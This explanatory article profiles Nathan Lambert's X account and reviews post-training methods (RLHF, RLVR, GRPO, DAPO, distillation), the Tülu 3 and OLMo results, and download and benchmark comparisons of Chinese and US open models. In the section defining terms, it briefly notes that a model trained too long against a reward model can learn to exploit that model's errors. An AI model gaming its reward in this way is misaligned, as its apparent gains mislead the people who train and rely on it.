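# Nathan Lambert's X account (@natolambert) on RLHF, post-training and open models

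## Who writes @natolambert and how the account is used

@natolambert is the X account of Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher who trains language models and writes about how others train them. Until the start of June 2026, Lambert led post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant, for the OLMo models at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. He now runs his own non-profit, Trillium Labs, and writes Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models. People follow the account mainly for its posts on post-training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's preferences as the training signal, and on open models, which outsiders can download and run themselves.

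In some posts, Lambert reports on models he helped to train. In others, he counts downloads, compares benchmark scores, recounts visits to laboratories, makes forecasts or argues about policy. To judge how far to trust a post, a reader needs to know what information Lambert had access to when he wrote it, which depends a good deal on where he was working.

### From microelectronics to Trillium Labs

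Lambert recounts his career in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*. He studied electrical engineering and arrived at the University of California, Berkeley, in August 2017 to do a PhD on microelectromechanical systems, machines small enough to sit on a chip. He decided almost at once that he should be working on AI. Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel, two of Berkeley's leading researchers in robot learning, both declined to advise him, but one of Levine's postdoctoral researchers took him on in 2018 or 2019. He finished his PhD in 2022. *Nathan Lambert*, his profile on the site of MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, lists two advisers, Kristofer Pister of the Berkeley Autonomous Microsystems Lab and Roberto Calandra of Meta AI Research. Lambert also interned at Facebook AI and DeepMind during his PhD.

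In May 2022 Lambert joined Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, and by his own account wasted his time there until ChatGPT came out. Many people then wanted RLHF explained. He already knew reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and wrote a blog post on RLHF that spread widely. Because of the post, Hugging Face had him form a team. He says he only learned about language models properly in 2023, so he was explaining RLHF to the public before he had much experience applying it.

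That summer he gave an RLHF tutorial at a machine-learning conference in Hawaii. There he met Luca Soldaini of Ai2, who told him the institute was hiring, and he started in October 2023. At Ai2 he made RewardBench, which he describes as the first test for the models that score answers during RLHF, and he worked on post-training for the Tülu and OLMo model families. Much of the job was coordination. He sent 40% more Slack messages than anyone else at Ai2 while finishing two of those projects, and won an award called "The Cat Herder" for it. He also writes that he gets more recognition for Ai2's success than he deserves, which matters when a release thread from his account is the best-known description of a team's work.

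Lambert writes in his farewell essay that after OLMo 3 was released in late 2025, he "never got a big post-training project off the ground" at Ai2. His experience of large training runs there therefore ends with OLMo 3, and his posts over the following months about newer methods at other labs draw more on reading, conversation and using the models than on a large run of his own.

The podcast directory Play Podcasts dates the audio version of the essay to 2 June 2026. In the essay, Lambert quotes a note he sent to colleagues the day before, his last day, so the job ended on or about 1 June. The MATS profile, written later, describes him as the founder of a "stealth AI lab", one he had not yet announced. The archive of Interconnects lists "Introducing Trillium Labs" under 2 October 2026, with the subtitle "Fostering the open science of frontier AI". Lambert (2026) calls it "my new post-training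 non-profit" in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*. The organisation's Hugging Face page, *Trillium Labs*, showed one member and no public models before the launch.

Lambert left Ai2 in June 2026 and is now executive director of Trillium Labs, but many profiles are out of date. Lawfare's *Nathan Lambert* and the page of the same title from Manning, which publishes his textbook on RLHF, still list him as post-training lead at Ai2. His own About page for Interconnects gives his current job and describes his work at Ai2 as past in the opening paragraph, but a line further down says he still trains models there.

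### Terms that the posts take for granted

Lambert writes for people who already know the vocabulary, and five terms come up constantly.

*Post-training* is everything developers do to a language model after its initial large-scale training on text to make it useful and well behaved. The initial training produces a base model, which predicts the next token (a word or part of one) and can continue a text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Lambert's slides for a November talk at Cornell, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026), list three post-training methods: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples; RLHF; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers usually go through many rounds. In each round, the model writes new answers, a scorer rates them, and further training favours the better ones. Lambert traces the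 term to OpenAI and its first prominent public use to the release of GPT-4 in 2023. As late as December 2024, Tech Brew's *AI2's new release aims to close the gap between open and closed* (2024) introduced post-training as a "lesser known part" of the process. By November 2026, Lambert was calling it the core lever of progress at the frontier.

*RLHF*, reinforcement learning from human feedback, suits tasks that have no answer key, such as writing a tactful letter. People pick the answer they prefer from two or more responses to the same prompt. A separate reward model learns from many such choices to predict which answers people will like, and the language model then trains to produce answers that score well with it. Because the reward model only approximates human judgement, a language model that trains against it for too long can learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

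*RLVR*, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the learned scorer with an automatic check. A program compares the final number in a maths answer with the known solution, or runs the model's code against tests, and the model gets a reward if the answer passes. This reward is much harder to dispute than a preference score, but the method only works for tasks where somebody can write the check. Lambert and his colleagues coined the name in their paper on Tülu 3 in late 2024.

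An *open-weight* model, such as Alibaba's Qwen or Moonshot AI's Kimi, has weights (the numbers set during training) that anyone can download and run. A company can run the model on its own machines and adapt it to its own work, but it cannot tell from the weights what text the model was trained on. Closed models such as Claude and GPT are available only through their makers' products or programming interfaces.

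A *fully open* model comes with its training data, code and intermediate checkpoints (copies saved during training) as well as its weights. OLMo is the standard example. Outsiders can repeat parts of the training, change one part of it, or search the data for the source of a model's behavior. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard in October, Lambert (2026) uses "open source" for models that come with their data and code, but elsewhere he calls them "fully open". He treats openness as a spectrum. Nvidia's Nemotron models are somewhere in the middle, because Nvidia publishes much but not all of the data behind them.

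### The account and the newsletter

In January 2026, SuperX, a third-party service that tracks X profiles, listed the account with about 60,000 followers and nearly 10,000 posts. The profile text at that date correctly named Ai2 and gave the account's subjects as reasoning, open models and reinforcement learning. For a recent period of unspecified length, SuperX counted 22,500 likes, 6,800 bookmarks and 1,300 reposts. Readers bookmarked posts about five times as often as they reposted them, as one might expect if they use the account for reference.

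Lambert regularly posts threads, some announcing a model and describing what its developers have released with it, and others walking through a research paper. He also writes short reactions to the day's news and asks followers what they think of new models. The replies include impressions from people who have used the model, though the respondents are a self-selected and unusually technical group. Some posts mainly direct readers to a new piece on Interconnects.

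Lambert writes more in his newsletter, Interconnects, than on X. He says he publishes one to three times a week, and the archive lists a dozen pieces, including podcasts, between 21 September and 14 November 2026. In *State of the blog, mid-2026* (2026), he reports just over 70,000 subscribers, of whom about 900 pay. He describes the writing as a map of how his thinking progresses, "sometimes a bit raw, sometimes a bit too technical", and intends it to start a conversation, so an essay there is closer to a long post than to a finished paper. In the same piece, he announced that all comments would go behind the paywall because popular posts were attracting many poor replies, many of them apparently machine-written. This makes X more important, because people who do not pay can still reply to him publicly there.

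The farewell essay of 2 June 2026 shows how Lambert turns short remarks into an essay. He had shared some opinions after hearing that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and a popular teacher of machine learning, was joining Anthropic, and the essay reproduces them as eight short paragraphs. Lambert does not say where he first shared them, but they read like a thread on X because each makes a point or two in a few sentences, without evidence. He argues that neutral academics used to explain new technology to the public and now companies that the public distrusts are doing it, that fear of missing out is pulling would-be professors into industry, and that China is on course to become the global home of AI research within a few years.

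The essay mostly adds qualifications to the post. Lambert writes that he doesn't blame people who leave for industry, that he came very close to leaving himself in the preceding weeks, and that the problem is how little support scientists get for taking bold positions in the public interest. Without them, the post reads as a complaint about other people's choices. The essay gives no further support for the forecast about China. Readers have to follow a link from a post to an essay to find out whether it leads to evidence or only to a fuller statement of the same opinion.

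### Aims and interests

Lambert calls himself a public scientist. In the farewell essay, he says that in this role he wants to clarify how frontier models are changing, create a "vibrant and diverse" ecosystem of open models, and build institutions that serve those two aims. He uses the account both to explain the field and to campaign for open models. He writes openly that he is trying to build a movement for open science, and that he chose not to make the newsletter his full-time work because commentary alone would not achieve it. He also runs the ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, and prepared testimony for Congress on the subject in September 2026.

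For most of the time that the account has been a source on language models, Lambert was also paid to build some of the models he promoted there. Publicity was part of his work, and he says he coached Ai2 on how to release models well. He believes that work no one knows about often has close to zero value. People have told him that they would not have heard of Ai2 without his writing, which he considers overblown but partly true. His role bears on which comparisons a release thread puts first and which it leaves out. It does not make the threads false, and anyone can check their main claims because OLMo's weights and data are public.

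Since June 2026 Lambert has been a paid adviser to Arcee AI, an American company that makes open-weight models, and to Mercor, which sells training data to AI developers. He discloses both roles on the newsletter's About page. He says he took them because he needs to catch up on how frontier laboratories do post-training, and that he would happily quit if he felt unable to speak his mind. He is also friends with the leadership of both companies. Their work overlaps considerably with what he writes about. Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models*, an interview with the company, presents its work as a big step for open models built in the United States and praises its frankness about cost, which Arcee put at $20 million for four models in six months. Any post after June 2026 in which he praises Arcee or discusses the market for training data concerns a business he has a paid connection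 to.

Lambert's other disclosures are less significant. He advised Tola Capital, an investment firm, in 2024. He says he invests only in index funds, stays out of funding rounds for companies in his field, and takes no advertising money. Interconnects earns money from subscriptions, which gives him a reason to post links to it, although he reports that its bank balance stayed near zero for months in 2026 and that he reinvested what it made. Trillium Labs is probably the larger interest now. In the Cornell slides, Lambert argues that complete, frontier-level post-training is becoming too difficult for outsiders, and that fixing this takes "a lot of funding and commitment". He may well be right, but he now heads an organisation that would benefit from such funding.

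### What the archives hold

No public archive has the whole account, which already had close to 10,000 posts at the start of 2026. The copies that survive outside X are mostly threads and posts attached to news stories, saved because readers or journalists found them striking at the time. Readers can use them to confirm that Lambert made a given statement on a given day, but not to work out how often he posts about a subject, whether his interest in it rose or fell, or how many forecasts he made that nobody saved. The missing forecasts complicate any attempt to score his predictions, because the surviving ones may be bolder than average.

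Quotations from Lambert also circulate without a clear source. On 6 November 2025 the programmer Simon Willison quoted a paragraph by Lambert about the rise of Chinese laboratories on his weblog. It reads much like a post, but it comes from an essay, "5 Thoughts on Kimi K2 Thinking". The newsletter has a dated archive, so it is the better place to trace how Lambert's views changed. The posts on X are more useful for his first reaction to an event, when a copy exists.

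## Posts based on training models: RLHF, Tülu and OLMo

On 21 November 2024 Lambert announced Tülu 3 in a thread on X. Tülu 3 is a set of language models that he and his colleagues at Ai2 post-trained from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. Meta had post-trained the same base models to make Llama 3.1 Instruct, and Lambert later said that beating Meta's version was a large part of the aim. Because both teams started from the same weights, comparing their models comes close to testing post-training alone.

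### The Tülu 3 recipe

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes three stages of training, each starting from the model the previous stage produced. The first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), used about 939,000 prompts. Some came from public collections of real conversations. Others were synthetic maths and coding problems, which the team had GPT-4o write while playing one of about 250,000 personas to keep the problems varied.

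The team then did preference tuning with direct preference optimization (DPO). Each training example is a prompt with two answers, one marked as better. DPO makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one, without a separate reward model. The team also tried classic RLHF, with a reward model and proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO took about 28 hours on two machines, compared with four hours on one for DPO, and scored slightly lower, though the team had not tuned it much. Tülu 3's 354,192 preference pairs came from a synthetic pipeline that compared answers from Tülu 3 and other models, so human judgement entered this stage only indirectly.

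The last stage was RLVR. The team collected about 30,000 prompts with answers that a program could check: grade-school maths from the GSM8K dataset, harder problems from MATH, and instructions with a testable constraint, such as a fixed number of paragraphs. For a prompt x and an answer y, training maximises

v(x, y) − β · KL(model ‖ starting model)

where v is 10 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. The KL term measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from where they started, and β sets the price of moving. When the team lowered β, the model drifted further and its average score across all tests usually fell. Adding a reward model's score to the automatic check made the results noisier.

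The team describes RLVR as a simplified form of earlier methods, and other researchers had already rewarded models for correct maths answers. Tülu 3 extended this approach to instruction-following and made it a regular stage in training a general assistant. Lambert now teaches RLVR in the 2026 video course that accompanies his textbook, *The RLHF Book*. In *Lecture 5*, he treats the clean split between RLVR and RLHF as mostly a teaching device, because developers now mix several kinds of reward.

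The table gives average scores on the 12 tests that the team used during development.

| Model | Small (7–8B parameters) | Large (70–72B parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 62.9 | 74.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 Instruct | 66.5 | 72.8 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 60.6 | 72.6 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 64.7 | 76.2 |
| Tülu 3 after RLVR | 65.1 | 76.2 |

Tülu 3 beat Llama 3.1 Instruct by about two points at each size. According to the paper's abstract, it also surpassed Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which is true of the large model but not the small one.

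Tülu 3's lead over Llama came from a few tests. At 8B, it was about ten points ahead on safety, ten on AlpacaEval 2, which rates chat answers, and nine on PopQA, a trivia test. Without these three, Llama led 70.6 to 70.2. At 70B, safety and AlpacaEval 2 more than account for the difference. Tülu 3 was the better choice for safety and chat, but Llama did a little better on the coding tests.

RLVR also contributed less than its later fame might suggest, adding 0.4 points to the small model's average and nothing to the large one's. It helped most on the skills it targeted, raising the small model's score from 84.3 to 87.6 on GSM8K and from 42.0 to 43.7 on MATH. The team had trained on those two benchmarks' practice problems, so the gains are on familiar kinds of question. RLVR helped the largest model more. Ai2 announced this 405B version in *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes* (2025),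 and its MATH score rose from 59.9 to 67.3 in the RLVR stage.

Anyone can check all this because Ai2 released the weights from every stage, along with the post-training data, code and tests. The breakdown by stage is the most useful part for judging the thread because it shows that most of the improvement came from DPO.

### From OLMo 2 to distillation from many teachers

Ai2 then used the same recipe on OLMo 2, whose base models it had trained itself. On 1 May 2025 Lambert posted a thread about the smallest, OLMo 2 1B. The team left the base model unused for months because its benchmark scores were middling, but it did well once they post-trained it. Only someone on the team could have reported this delay and the reason for it. This is one case, but it is a good reason not to rank base models by their raw scores if the plan is to post-train them.

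DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, gave reinforcement learning a far larger role. DeepSeek first trained a base model with reinforcement learning alone to get examples of long reasoning. It then did some supervised fine-tuning of the main model on these examples, ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, fine-tuned again on the best answers, and finished with more reinforcement learning.

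Ai2 released OLMo 3 in November 2025. Lambert announced it on Bluesky as "the best 32B base model" and the best 7B "Western" thinking and instruct models, in a post preserved in timkellogg.me's *Bluesky Thread* (2025). The word "Western" excludes China's Qwen models, the obvious rival at the time.

Lambert was more candid about OLMo 3 after leaving Ai2. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a podcast from the summer of 2026, he calls it a major accomplishment for the people involved but also late, rigid and simple. The team had added reasoning to the Tülu 3 recipe, which he considers easier than rebuilding R1's recipe but with a lower ceiling. He blames the limits of Ai2's organisation, because a more complicated recipe needs more teams working in parallel. Timbers, who worked on OLMo 3 with him, thinks that nine months after R1 was not a bad turnaround.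 Lambert also doubts that an R1-style recipe would have helped models as small as OLMo's.

In the same episode they describe multi-teacher on-policy distillation, a method that several leading open-weight developers had adopted by 2026. A developer first trains a separate specialist model for each field, such as maths or coding, using fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. A general model, the student, then writes its own answers to prompts from all the fields. At every token, training compares the student's probabilities with those of the relevant specialist and penalises the student for favouring tokens to which the specialist assigns low probability. The student therefore gets feedback on every token, whereas RLVR gives it one pass or fail for the whole answer.

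Xiaomi's MiMo Flash V2 introduced the method in January 2026 with about six specialists, and DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scaled it to more than ten. Lambert gives two main reasons for the change: training one model on maths, code and agent tasks together eventually makes it worse at some of them, and separate teams can build specialists at the same time. Some models, such as GLM-5, instead went through reasoning, agent and general reinforcement learning in turn. Timbers points out that DPO, which improved Tülu 3 the most, had disappeared from nearly all the leading recipes. The Tülu 3 thread is still a good guide to how a small team post-trained a model in 2024, but it no longer describes how frontier models are trained.

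### The threads on GRPO and DAPO

In March 2025 Lambert posted threads explaining two reinforcement learning algorithms that other laboratories had developed. Readers can check his explanations against the published papers.

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). In PPO, a second model, often as large as the one in training, estimates how much reward to expect, and the algorithm reinforces answers that beat the estimate. GRPO drops the second model, which saves a lot of memory. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the estimate. The advantage of answer i, which determines how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from it, is

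Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is the reward for that answer, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ 1.73 and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58, so the eight advantages add up to zero. Training makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

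*DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, describes four changes to GRPO. The team made them after training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B with plain GRPO and scoring 30 on AIME 2024, a hard maths competition. DeepSeek had reported 47 from the same base model.

- *Clip-Higher.* GRPO limits how much a token's probability can rise in one update, typically to 1.2 times its old value. A token at 1% can therefore reach only 1.2%, while a token at 90% has all the room it needs. Rare ideas stay rare and the answers become nearly identical. DAPO raises the upper limit to 1.28 and leaves the lower one alone.
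- *Dynamic sampling.* Prompts that the model always or never solves carry no signal, so the system discards them and keeps sampling until the batch is full of useful ones.
- *Token-level loss.* GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer first and then over the answers, so a token in a long answer counts for less than one in a short answer. DAPO gives every token in the group the same weight.
- *Overlong reward shaping.* A program that cuts off a long answer and marks it wrong may punish sound reasoning. The team first ignored such answers in training, then added a penalty that grows gradually from 16,384 tokens to 20,480.

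The score rose to 36 when the team ignored cut-off answers, then to 38 with Clip-Higher, 41 with the gradual length penalty, 42 with token-level loss and 50 with dynamic sampling. DAPO needed half as many training steps as DeepSeek's run. The eight points for dynamic sampling look like the largest contribution, but the team added the changes one after another, and the gain from each might have been different in another order.

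Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, object to two divisions in GRPO, and their version, Dr. GRPO, removes both. The first is division by the standard deviation, which in the example above multiplies the signal by 1/0.433, or about 2.3. The multiplier would be 2 if four of the eight answers were correct, and about 3 if only one were. Very easy and very hard questions therefore get extra weight for no good reason. Without the division, the advantages in the example are 0.75 and −0.25.

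Their other objection is that GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. A wrong answer of 4,000 tokens therefore receives a quarter of the per-token penalty of a 1,000-token one, and the model can learn to write longer answers when it is wrong. Researchers had often taken growing answers as a sign of deeper reasoning, but Liu and colleagues showed that some of the growth may come from the formula. Dr. GRPO shortened the wrong answers and kept accuracy about the same. DAPO's token-level loss also fixes much of the length problem, but DAPO still divides by the standard deviation.

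### Inferences about o1 and o3

Lambert has also tried to work out how closed models are trained, without such papers to go on. The best-known case is OpenAI's o1, which writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, written soon after the model came out in September 2024, he concluded that o1 searched while answering, by producing several candidates for each step of its reasoning, scoring them and continuing from there. He pointed to the high price and to an OpenAI chart in which accuracy rose with the computing power spent on an answer, which suggested that OpenAI could choose how widely to search. Lambert reported that an OpenAI representative had already said o1 was a model and "not a system", but he thought this might not be the whole story.

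On 4 December 2024, Lambert reversed his view in the Interconnects post *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*. He now thought o1 was one model writing one long chain of thought, after a great deal of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. He also had a simpler explanation for the chart, which was that sampling many answers to each question and plotting accuracy by answer length can produce a similar curve without any search.

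Some of his evidence came from his own lab. When the Tülu 3 team left RLVR running well past the useful point, the model began to write phrases like "wait, let me check that" several times in one answer, much as o1 did. *o1 a technical primer*, an outside analysis, cites this observation in its account of o1. The evidence is suggestive but limited, because Liu and colleagues later found such phrases in nearly all the base models they tested, including the one behind R1, before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may simply have made the phrases more frequent. They also found that answers with more self-checking were not necessarily more accurate.

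When OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, Lambert posted on X that it involved no new training or inference method. Others guessed that it searched over many chains of thought with the help of a second model. In a comment on Interconnects, Lambert wrote that many people at OpenAI had given him "a nod of approval" for retracting his first theory of o1, and that he was "standing strong with o3 being simple". Readers cannot check what unnamed employees told him, but OpenAI's public statements are consistent with his view. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling* reports that OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese described the o-series as still "just" language models, trained with reinforcement learning. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI attributes the gains to more reinforcement learning and more computing power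 when answering.

DeepSeek's R1 learned long, self-correcting reasoning through large-scale reinforcement learning, which is independent evidence that a model like o1 does not require search. That makes Lambert's second theory much more plausible than his first, although it doesn't prove what OpenAI did. His claim about o3 needs a qualification, because the model's headline scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles did not come from a single chain of thought. The testers sampled either 6 or 1,024 answers per task. "No new method" can still be right, since sampling many answers and taking the most common one is an old technique, which Lambert guessed OpenAI's "pro" mode used.

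### When wrong rewards also work

Lambert co-wrote *Spurious Rewards* (2025), which posed a serious challenge to research on RLVR. He and his colleagues trained Qwen's maths models with rewards that were unrelated to correctness or favoured wrong answers. According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), the models still improved substantially on maths tests.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) follows the same design and defines the rewards precisely. A random reward gives each answer 1 or 0 by coin toss. An inverted reward gives 1 to wrong answers and 0 to correct ones. Another version rewards the model for repeating a wrong answer it often gives. None of these rewards can teach mathematics. With random rewards, GRPO should not even favour one answer over another on average, because each has the same chance of a positive advantage. The improvement must come from something already in the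 model or from a side effect of the algorithm.

Researchers disagree about which. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the effect to contamination. Some of the test problems were probably in Qwen's earlier training data, and the new training helped it recall them. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* also finds memorisation and traces it to particular layers of the network. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) examines the algorithm instead. It used training data that is not among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources, and it finds that random rewards, combined with the limits on each update, mainly change how varied the model's answers are. These explanations are compatible, and each may account for part of the effect.

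Liu and colleagues had already found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score depended heavily on the prompt format. On a set of 500 MATH problems, the model scored 69.0 with the bare question, 50.6 with Qwen's own chat format, and 0.0 with the format DeepSeek used for R1. A training run that starts from the chat format could therefore gain more than 18 points just by teaching the model to answer as it already answers the bare question. Someone who saw only the scores before and after training might conclude that the model had learned to reason.

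This matters for the papers Lambert explained in March 2025. The DAPO team reported its results on Qwen2.5-32B, and Liu and colleagues got their best score with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The comparisons between algorithms can still be informative because each starts from the same model, but they don't show that the same changes would help other models. Tülu 3's results are less exposed to this problem because they come from Llama, but its gains from RLVR were also much smaller.

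A more convincing experiment would repeat the training on several model families and include a run with random rewards as a control. Fully open models help with such experiments. OLMo 3 includes a version trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, and researchers can search its training data for the test questions before crediting the algorithm with an improvement.

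## Posts based on counts, benchmarks and visits: US and Chinese open models

In July 2025 Lambert posted a thread pointing out that the top-ranked open models were Chinese. Many of his later posts on open models build on that observation. The claim that China leads can mean that its models are better or that more people use them. Benchmarks give some evidence of quality, but Lambert had to build his own count to measure use.

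### Counting downloads

He made the count with Florian Brand, his regular co-author on open models, who works at the AI start-up Prime Intellect. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT, mainly through their downloads from Hugging Face. By March 2026 Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. China overtook the United States in downloads in late July 2025, the month of Lambert's thread. It had taken the lead in quality by December 2024, when the best Chinese open model passed the best American one on Arena, a site where people choose between two anonymous answers.

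Alibaba's Qwen accounts for about four fifths of the Chinese total, with 942 million downloads. Meta's Llama has 476 million. The newer American developers are far behind. Nvidia has 31 million, and Ai2, with OLMo, has 15 million. In February 2026, 69% of newly uploaded fine-tuned models and other adaptations started from Qwen and 11% from Llama, whose share had peaked at 44% in August 2024.

A download here means any request for a model's files. An automated test that fetches the same small model every night adds to the count each time, while a bank that copies a model to its own servers and uses it for a year may add one. The count also leaves out other sites such as ModelScope, a Chinese alternative to Hugging Face. Lambert and Brand acknowledge these limits but argue that the other available data show the same trend. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different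 models, the Chinese share of open-model use rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. That figure covers only the ten most used open models each month and also leaves out private use.

The exact date of the crossover is somewhat uncertain because the series combines two sources. Up to July 2025 it uses Hugging Face's own records, from which Lambert and Brand removed abnormal spikes. From August they add unfiltered counts that they collected themselves. This change could make the later growth look steeper, and China took the lead almost exactly when it occurred, but it is unlikely to explain a lead of more than 400 million. Lambert and Brand also give two totals for all downloads, 2.04 billion and "over 3 billion", without reconciling them.

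Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters make up about three quarters of the download count, which is a more serious problem for anyone using it to judge the frontier. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had as many downloads as OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Among models above 250 billion parameters, DeepSeek leads with 47% of downloads. Qwen's lead is therefore good evidence of which models people find convenient to run and adapt, but weak evidence of which country has the most capable one.

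Lambert and Brand try to correct for size with what they call the relative adoption metric. They divide a model's downloads after a given number of days by the downloads that the tenth-ranked model of similar size had at the same age:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

Here D is the number of downloads of model m after t days, and C₁₀ is the tenth-place figure for its size group b. Qwen3.5-4B, for example, had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days against a tenth-place figure of 500,000, so it scored 4.8. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about 20 after six months and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super about 11 after two months, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1. By this measure, some American models were doing very well in the size groups where they competed, which the headline totals don't show.

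Download counts also change slowly after bad news. On 4 and 5 March 2026, Lambert posted about departures from Alibaba's Qwen team. A model family can keep its users long after its builders leave, and Llama was still second in total downloads after a year with few releases. Alibaba still announced Qwen 3.8, a 2.4-trillion-parameter model, in July. Lambert expected it to be less of a breakthrough than its rivals, but he thought Qwen's largest models had always been weaker than its small ones, so his expectation is not evidence that the departures did damage.

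### How many months behind

For capability, Lambert usually says how many months an open model is behind the best closed ones. The calculation needs an index that puts all models on one scale. If an open model scores s, then

months behind today = today's date − the date on which a public closed model first scored at least s

Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) reports that Ergo scored 323 on the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company. Claude Fable 5 had reached that level on 9 June, so Ergo was 177 days behind when Raschka published his figures on 3 December.

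Lambert and Brand (2026) also put Ergo six months behind in *Podcast #21*, released on 2 December. Lambert said that Chinese models had usually been four to six months behind and American ones eight to nine, so Ergo was the first American open model to come within the Chinese range. That is true only of recent years, because Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, by Raschka's figures.

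Lambert explains the calculation slightly differently. He counts from the closed model that Ergo "finally surpassed", which he names as GPT-5.5, whereas Raschka counts from the first closed model to match Ergo. The best closed score jumps when a new model comes out, so an open model's score can fall between those of two successive closed models. Both methods give about six months for Ergo, but they could differ a good deal if those two models came out far apart.

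Raschka estimates a lag of three months for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kimi's score of 337 matches that of Claude Fable 5.1, which came out 64 days before Kimi's weights and 93 days before Raschka's article. A lag counted to the date of writing grows daily until someone releases a better open model, so estimates made at launch are smaller than later ones. Raschka's estimate also covers one unusually strong model, while Lambert's four to six months describes Chinese models over a longer period and on more than one index.

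Estimates for the same model can differ too. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released its weights later that month. Raschka puts it 95 days behind at release. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Lambert wrote that the gap had fallen to perhaps three to five months, from a much-debated six to nine. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought the model was at least four months behind and more likely six, partly because he expected it to do better on benchmarks than in practice.

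The choice of tests matters at least as much as the dates. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can more easily prepare a model for questions they have seen, so public benchmarks probably make open models look better than they are. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of three months on its own index, and Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) cites a later Epoch figure of four months.

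Trends also depend on which tests are used. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, June 2026) extended the trend on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that the gap would reach zero on the date in the title. Dborin did not believe this projection, and when he repeated the calculation for 18 separate benchmarks, the average gap was just under five months and had hardly changed. On 3 December, Raschka still found a gap of three months.

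### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the new index

In October 2026 Lambert posted a thread asking people for their impressions of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were not yet out. Willison reported that Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 on its Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. On the podcast of 25 October, Lambert said the replies were mixed, with many people unimpressed and others finding the model fine.

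Brand suggested that the tests in the index were fairly short and gave the model an exact goal, while real work often requires it to explore first. Lambert thought this was a fair criticism of such a large model, because people who only need routine coding can use a smaller one that is faster and cheaper. He also pointed to Terminal-Bench Science, where Kimi K3.1 Pro scored about 20 points below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

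Within days Artificial Analysis replaced its index with version 5, which gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general ability. Eight closed models now ranked above Kimi K3.1 Pro, which fell only because the tests had changed. In an essay of 28 October, Lambert wrote that the old index had made open models look better than they were, and that the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic were well ahead in flexibility and reliability. He thinks that even the best open developers train towards benchmarks "a little" and that their models cover a narrower range of skills, with science the clearest weakness.

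He sees problems with version 5 too. It ranked GPT-6.1 Terra above Claude Fable 5.1, which he took as a sign of strain, and it relies more on private questions, which outsiders cannot check for mistakes. He also expected open developers to make large gains on it within two or three months. If they do, timing will partly explain why the gaps are small on established tests and large on new ones. Brand helped the research firm SemiAnalysis choose benchmarks, and the firm deals with this problem by judging each period's models on the tests that mattered then.

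Launch campaigns can distort the replies to a thread like Lambert's. Someone on X shared what appeared to be instructions for promoters of Kimi K3.1 Pro to hide that they were paid. Lambert said nobody had corroborated the post, as far as he knew, but that many companies did this sort of thing.

### What the licences allow

Open-weight models can still have licence restrictions. Lambert posted the terms of Kimi K3's licence in July 2026, and Latent Space's *Much ado about Open Weights* (2026) cites his post among others. Under the licence, a hosting company with revenue above $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3".

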